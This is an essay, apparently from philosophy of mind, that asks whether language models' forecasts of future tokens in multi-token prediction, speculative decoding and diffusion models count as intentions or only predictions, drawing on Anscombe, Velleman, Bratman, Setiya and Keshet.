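*Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting an action from deciding on it, using a case in which a volunteer lets neuroscientists implant a chip that controls the volunteer's thoughts and behaviour. The scientists say they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, and the volunteer believes them and predicts the walk. Deciding to go for a walk would also have given the volunteer a view of the future, but one based on reasons for walking.

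In Anscombe's best-known example, a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to try to correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. But if the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in his record, and he should change the word. It makes no difference whether the shopper wrote the list himself or his wife gave it to him, since an order and an intention have the same relation to what he buys.

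Schwenkler notes that a mismatch isn't always a mistake, because the shop may have run out of butter or the man may have changed his mind. Schwenkler adds that the difference shows in what people do next. A shopper who notices that he has picked up margarine puts it back and looks for butter, whereas someone who picked up the packet only to see what it was just corrects their opinion. Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, gives the example of a person who thinks they are drinking their own coffee and learns that it is someone else's. They put the cup down and pick up their own, rather than accepting the correction and carrying on drinking.

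### How knowledge can be a cause

Anscombe takes the phrase "the cause of what it understands" from Thomas Aquinas, who contrasted such knowledge with knowledge derived from its objects. The detective's knowledge is derived from its object, because he knows about the butter only if there is butter in the basket. To illustrate knowledge that causes its object, Anscombe imagines a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders. He can't see the site and gets no reports, so he has to settle every point in the right order himself.

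She uses "cause" to mean a formal cause, which makes something the kind of thing it is, rather than something that sets it in motion. In Schwenkler's example, a cook named Vashti cracks an egg to make a soufflé. She could make the same movements while preparing an omelette, but her understanding of what she is doing makes them part of making a soufflé and makes cracking the egg a means to it.

This can't be enough, because a thought might match a movement without influencing it. Wittgenstein imagined leaves in the wind saying "Now I'll go this way" as the wind blew them that way. Schwenkler, drawing on Aquinas, adds that practical knowledge must concern something within the knower's power and aim at producing it. So to be an intention, a model's forecast would have to guide the text and be what the text is supposed to match, as well as come true.

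### What gives way when a model writes from left to right

Engineers train an MTP head on text that other people wrote. If the head favours *umbrella* but the text has *aspirin*, training changes the model, not the text. The head is like a detective who has followed thousands of shoppers and now writes down what they will buy. His notes are still a record, because he corrects them when a shopper buys something else.

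Training alone doesn't settle whether a forecast is an intention or a prediction, because people can learn something one way and use it another. A child might learn about shopping lists by copying down what other people buy, and then use a list to decide what to buy. So we also have to look at what the head does when the model writes. In speculative decoding, the software replaces draft tokens that are rejected, and even the accepted ones don't affect what the text is likely to say.

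An ordinary model's next-token probabilities control the text, and in that respect they work like an order to the sampling software. But suppose the model gives *umbrella* a probability of 0.95 after *Take an*, and the software happens to draw *apple*. The model takes *apple* as given and predicts whatever usually follows it, perhaps some advice about lunch. This is like a shopper finding margarine in the basket and changing the shopping list to match. The model could instead write "or rather, an umbrella", which would treat *apple* as a mistake in performance. Researchers could measure how often a model corrects itself this way by inserting unlikely words into its answers.

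### A canvas can change in either direction

In masked diffusion, the remaining forecasts have to fit whatever the software has already filled in. When the software drew *coat* in the earlier example, the model did nothing to restore *umbrella*. But the article then had to fit *coat*, as if *coat* were an item on a list, so *an* in that position would have been an error in the text.

DiffusionGemma can do something closer to what the shopper does. If the software puts *giraffe* in the noun's position while the self-conditioning blend is mostly *umbrella*, the model can predict *umbrella* again at the next step, so that *giraffe* disappears and the text changes to match the forecast. But DiffusionGemma learned to do this by repairing damaged passages of other people's writing, so it would presumably replace a random word in a stranger's sentence too. A proofreader can make the same correction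 without carrying out an intention to write the sentence.

An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would choose a canvas on which *umbrella* and *coat* fit equally well, so that only the blend favoured *umbrella*, and put a random token in the noun's position. They would then run the next step many times with the blend and many times with it set to zero. If *umbrella* came back 80% of the time with the blend and 50% without it, the model's earlier forecast would account for the extra 30 percentage points. A proofreader seeing the page for the first time would have no such preference. Researchers have already shown in the letter puzzle that a forecast at one position can change the text at another.

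Later text can also correct earlier text, as when DiffusionGemma's working on the square numbers led it to change a 9 to an 8. This revision is more like a change of plan than a correction to a detective's record, because the arithmetic was the reason for it. If a shopper rereads the recipe, finds that it needs oil and crosses out "butter", he still has a shopping list. The list would become a record only if he crossed out "butter" because there was margarine in the basket.

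On other questions, DiffusionGemma settled on a wrong answer too early and then couldn't change it. Such a forecast strongly controls the text, but it is like a shopping list that the shopper can't change even after discovering that he has misread the recipe. If resistance to change were enough to make a forecast an intention, the model's worst errors would be among its clearest intentions. An intention should also change in response to reasons, such as a failed calculation, while resisting accidents, such as a stray *giraffe*. DiffusionGemma's forecasts sometimes do both, but nobody has shown that they do so reliably.

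### Does training by reward change the verdict?

Ordinary training raises or lowers each token's score according to a fixed text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i, the change in its score is proportional to

yᵢ − pᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for every other token. In training by reward, the model writes its own text and receives a score R for the result. In the simplest version, the change is proportional to

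(R − b)(yᵢ − pᵢ)

where yᵢ is now 1 for the token that the software drew, and b is the average reward. Suppose that the model has written *Take an* and gives *umbrella* a probability of 0.95. If the training text has *aspirin* there, ordinary training pushes *umbrella* down by 0.95, however good the advice would have been. If the software draws *umbrella* and the answer earns a reward of 1 against an average of 0.5, training by reward pushes *umbrella* up by 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025. If the answer earns nothing, *umbrella* goes down by the same amount.

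When a reward is used, the text is judged against a standard instead of setting it, so a bad result counts as a mistake in performance. The people who designed the reward set that standard. This needn't matter in itself, since the shopper's wife can write his list, but the standard is not the model's forecast. A model that forecast *coat* and then wrote *umbrella* would earn the same reward as one that had forecast *umbrella* all along, because the formula doesn't compare the text with what the model expected to write.

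DiffusionGemma's second stage of training, which used rewards, also brought its early predictions closer to the text it would have produced with more time. But training still adjusts the forecasts to fit the text, much as a detective who follows only one shopper learns to predict what he will buy.

A different reward could make a forecast guide the writing, as a shopping list guides a shopper. Engineers could have the model announce what it will recommend, hold the announcement fixed, and reward the model only when its advice carries the announcement out. Training would then change the writing to fit the announcement. The engineers would have to choose some of the announcements themselves, because otherwise the model might learn to announce only what it was going to write anyway, and its announcements would still be only predictions.

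### Forecasting words and performing an act

A forecast that guides the text may still not be a plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as partial plans that people fill in as circumstances change. These plans ought to be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs. Someone who intends to spend all of Monday in New York and also all of Monday in Los Angeles has made a mistake before acting on either intention. Separate prediction heads that allow "New Angeles" do not make this mistake, because each head only has to be right about its own position.

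A diffusion model that fills one position at a time avoids this problem, but a coherent sequence of words is still not a plan. A plan has an order of means and ends, which Anscombe brings out by repeatedly asking "Why?" A person writes *an* in order to write *umbrella*, writes *umbrella* to recommend one, and recommends one to keep somebody dry. A forecast of the tokens includes only *an* and *umbrella*, and it gives their order without making one the reason for the other.

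The forecast also leaves open what the model is doing with the words. If a model forecasts "I am sorry" with near certainty, the words might still be an apology, condolences, a line in a story or the start of a refusal. Anscombe suggests that people can do some things only intentionally, perhaps including greeting and promising. Apologising seems to be another. If so, a model could correctly forecast and then write every word of an apology without apologising.

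Even a word's meaning may depend on more than the forecast. In an example from *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", and her intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A forecast that gives *bat* a probability of 0.99 doesn't show which meaning is intended. The model's hidden states might, if they differ depending on whether the next sentence will be about wings or cricket. A probe of those states could therefore find more of what an intention needs than the forecast contains.

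A model can print "Because it looks like rain" whether or not the rain was its reason for giving the advice, so we need another way to find out what the reason was.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test of intention that doesn't rely on a model's self-reports. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would no longer want to water them if they were going to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

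To apply the test to the umbrella example with invented numbers, suppose a model gets 1 point if the user stays dry and loses 0.1 for giving advice. Advising an umbrella keeps the user dry 90% of the time, so it scores 0.8 on average. "Enjoy your walk" loses no points and keeps the user dry 30% of the time, so it scores 0.3. If the user were certain to stay dry after "Enjoy your walk", that answer would score 1, and a model that chooses the best answer would switch to it. By this test, the model intends to keep the user dry. Suppose the advice also leads the user to buy an umbrella. Guaranteeing the sale after "Enjoy your walk" would leave that answer at 0.3 if the user still got wet as often. The model would still advise an umbrella, so the sale is a side effect.

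Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentional action and from intentions for the future. Their definition doesn't mention forecasts of words, so a one-token-at-a-time model could pass this test as easily as a diffusion model, and a model with perfect forecasts could fail it. Passing would show that the model's choice of answer depended on an end, which is a good part of what "Because it looks like rain" implies, but it would not show that the model knew what it was doing.

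### If an intention is a kind of expectation

Some philosophers draw the line between intention and prediction differently, and David Velleman's early view is the most favourable to these models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he held that an intention is an expectation that makes itself come true, is motivated by a desire for it to come true, and represents itself as an expectation of this kind. DiffusionGemma's forecasts can meet the first condition, since a blend that favours *umbrella* can make *umbrella* more likely at the next step. The draft tokens in strict speculative decoding don't meet it.

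The other conditions exclude self-fulfilling beliefs that aren't intentions. Notes on Velleman from MIT OpenCourseWare mention an insomniac whose belief that he won't fall asleep keeps him awake, though he doesn't intend to stay awake. A model's forecast could be self-fulfilling in the same unwanted way. Velleman later replaced the desire with an aim or disposition below the level of the whole person, which is easier to attribute to a model that has learned to keep its text consistent. It is much less clear whether a forecast could represent itself as self-fulfilling.

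Bratman objected that Velleman's view treats too many expectations as motivating. If people have a general tendency to make their expectations come true, then expecting to trip over a step or mispronounce a word should motivate them as strongly as an intention does. Language models illustrate the problem, because a model trained to continue text with the most likely words may forecast a mistake and so help produce it. When DiffusionGemma locks in a wrong answer, Velleman's first condition is met, but it would be odd to say that the model meant to get the answer wrong.

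Kieran Setiya also connects intention with belief, but more cautiously. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, quotes Setiya's condition on intentional action. Under this condition, people who do something intentionally believe that they are doing it, or are at least more confident of it than they would otherwise be, or else they do it by doing other things of which this is true. The experiment with the blend switched on and off would measure something similar, namely how much a model's earlier forecast raises the probability of *umbrella* when the canvas stays the same. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Setiya, greater confidence isn't enough, because an intention must also be able to guide and motivate action through practical thought.

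For Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, to intend something is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it, so the source of the belief matters too. *Intention as Belief* (2021) goes further, proposing that in the basic case, intending to do something, believing that one will do it and the fact that one will do it are the same thing. This fits next-token prediction surprisingly well. After *Take an*, the model's forecast of *umbrella* and its tendency to write *umbrella* are the same number, 0.95, if the software samples from the probabilities unchanged. An MTP head's forecast can differ from what the model tends to write, so on this point the ordinary model comes closer to intending. But to count as an intention, the 0.95 would still have to come from practical reasoning rather than from a habit learned from other people's sentences.

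Other philosophers would not accept any forecast as an intention, however it arose. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, argues that anyone who intends something must have a belief about what they will do, but that the intention isn't even partly that belief. Campbell reads Anscombe as holding that practical knowledge involves an intention in the way that ordinary knowledge involves a belief. On either view, making a model's forecasts more accurate would not turn them into intentions. Campbell does think of knowledge in general as the ability to use a fact as a reason, and the designs differ in this ability. A diffusion model can use the fact that a later word will be *coat* when it chooses *a*, but an ordinary model can't, because it hasn't sampled the later word yet.

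Schwenkler argues that practical knowledge can sometimes depend on observation. He adapts Anscombe's example of a man who pumps poisoned water into a house's supply. In his version, the pipe often breaks, and as the man pumps, he checks a device that shows him the poison is reaching the house. He knows what he is doing partly by looking, but this knowledge is still practical because he uses it to guide his action.

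An ordinary model already does something like this when it corrects an error in its code. If Schwenkler is right, forecasting a block of text in advance would be convenient but not necessary. Anscombe suggests testing the original poisoner, who claims that he is only doing his job, by telling him that the poison is old and won't work and seeing whether he minds. Similarly, one could tell a model that the user's umbrella is broken. If the model was trying to keep the user dry, it should change its advice, whether it had predicted one word ahead or 256.

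### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not agents that can bear moral responsibility, because responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent must have states that are about things for the agent itself, and it must be able to take its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows 22°C meets neither requirement. Its reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way, and a wrong reading makes it faulty, not mistaken. Keshet thinks that language models also fail to meet both requirements.

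The title refers to the random draw. A model may answer the same question differently each time, which can look like choosing, but Keshet replies that randomness makes the answer unpredictable without making the model its author. That seems right, but it barely applies to a model that always writes its most probable token, where Keshet's case depends on the claims about meaning and ownership.

Keshet also describes training as predicting the next token of existing text, with no sampling until the model is in use. This leaves out training by reward, in which a model learns from text it has sampled itself. Keshet's account of how models come to write as they do is therefore incomplete for DiffusionGemma. This doesn't refute the argument, since a thermometer wouldn't start to understand temperature if engineers rewarded it for accurate readings.

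Functionalists, who identify mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, have a better reply. Keshet considers functionalism and answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists usually also care about the causes inside a system. Two systems could give the same answers while only one had a state that guided its words, resisted accidental disruption and changed in response to reasons. A functionalist would count such a state as evidence of intention, and the experiments with altered drafts test for parts of it. If Keshet's view is that no discovery about a model's internal organisation could ever be enough, it assumes that functionalism is false and gives functionalists no reason to agree.

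Functionalism doesn't automatically make the models agents, though. A prediction head whose drafts leave the text's probabilities unchanged functions as a record, and functionalists should classify it as one. They would also have to decide how much of an intention's role a state must play to count as an intention. Keshet points out that a model may say that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without any capacity to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves, but others can usually hold them to what they said. A model that could treat its own earlier announcement as a standard for what it writes next, even when a different continuation had become more likely, would be using the announcement as the shopper uses his list.
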